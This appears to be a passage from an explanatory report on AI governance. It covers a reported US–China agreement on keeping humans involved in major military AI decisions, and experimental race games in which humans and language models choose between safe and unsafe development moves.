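Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November produced the only joint step of 2026 that concerns autonomy itself. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and that a person must be involved before any major operation begins (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi called more broadly for the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

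A spoken summary by one side is much weaker than a treaty. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or only that an officer watches a screen, as in the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine. The published remarks do not define a major action or provide for inspections. The agreement covers only military decisions, so companies in both countries may build whatever agents they like. Still, the two states at the centre of the race have apparently accepted that they can discuss limiting autonomy together, which the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have struggled to achieve.

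Neither government treats the agreement as a reason to stop competing. Bessent said in the same interview that American companies had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected.

### Experiments with race games

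Each real pause happens only once and for many reasons, which makes the reasons hard to separate. In a laboratory, researchers can repeat a simplified race and change one thing at a time. Han and colleagues built a model of a repeated AI race, and Domingos and Han had people play a two-player version. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes both and reports a version of the game played by language models.

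In each round, two companies secretly choose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each round also pays a small amount:

| Own choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasts at least five rounds, then has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it averages nine. The company that is further ahead wins 100, or the two split it if they tie. A winner then risks losing everything, prize and earnings alike, with probability

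(maximum risk) × (share of rounds in which it chose Unsafe).

The experimenters set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90%. A company that finishes behind never faces this draw, however careless it was.

These rules give the following average payoffs to a company that makes the same choice in every round:

| What the two companies do | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
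| It is Unsafe, the rival is Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Both Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| It is Safe, the rival is Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

At 10%, a company does better by choosing Unsafe, whatever its rival does, and two companies that both choose Unsafe earn slightly more than two that both avoid it. At 60% and 90%, each company does best by making the same choice as its rival, as in the trust dilemmas of Roussel and colleagues.

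But companies can change course, and a small cut in safety can be worth more than a large one. In a nine-round race at 90% risk, a company that chooses Unsafe once against a rival that is always Safe finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize, with only a 10% chance of losing it. It averages about 99, compared with 59 if it had always chosen Safe. If the rival copies the move in the next round and both then play Safe, they tie, and the company that cut first averages 54, less than if it had stayed Safe. Restraint in this game therefore depends on the rival being able to see a cut in safety and respond before the race ends.

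In Han's evolutionary model, where successful strategies become more common, this kind of copying appears when the danger is high. At 10% risk, the most common strategy is to always play Unsafe. At 60%, it is to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90%, to start with Safe and then copy. A tool limit that made accidents less destructive could therefore move players back toward always playing Unsafe, as the formal models also suggested.

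Domingos and Han's preregistered comparison of the 60% and 90% risk conditions, however, found no clear difference in how people behaved. Their exploratory analysis linked later Unsafe choices to the rival's previous move, whether a player was ahead or behind, and the player's own first move. These links need to be confirmed in a new experiment, but if they hold up, how a race starts and whether rivals can see each other's restraint may matter more than the level of risk. The players learned their rival's choice after every round, though, whereas other AI companies had to take OpenAI's word for its pause.

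Before interpreting the choices of seven language models, Pham and colleagues asked each model 41 types of question to check that it understood the game. Some models could recite the rules but couldn't track who was ahead or calculate an expected payoff. Choices sometimes changed when the researchers supplied correct arithmetic or relabelled the possible answers, although the game was the same. Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe play could respond quite differently to a rival's moves.

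In races with three to five models, Unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily with the size of the group, and the effect of being ahead or behind varied with the model and the personality described in the prompt. Groups of different sizes are harder to compare because the companies share the same total income in each round. If every company chooses Safe, each earns 1.0 in a group of two but loses 0.2 in a group of five, so adding competitors changes the payoff for safety as well as the number of rivals.

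The researchers call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models, prompts and settings they tested. They warn that "Safe" and "Unsafe" are only names for moves in a game, and don't measure a model's general safety or its fitness to act autonomously. Neither move corresponds to giving up agents. In all these games, both companies keep competing for the same prize, and the players choose only how fast to pursue it.
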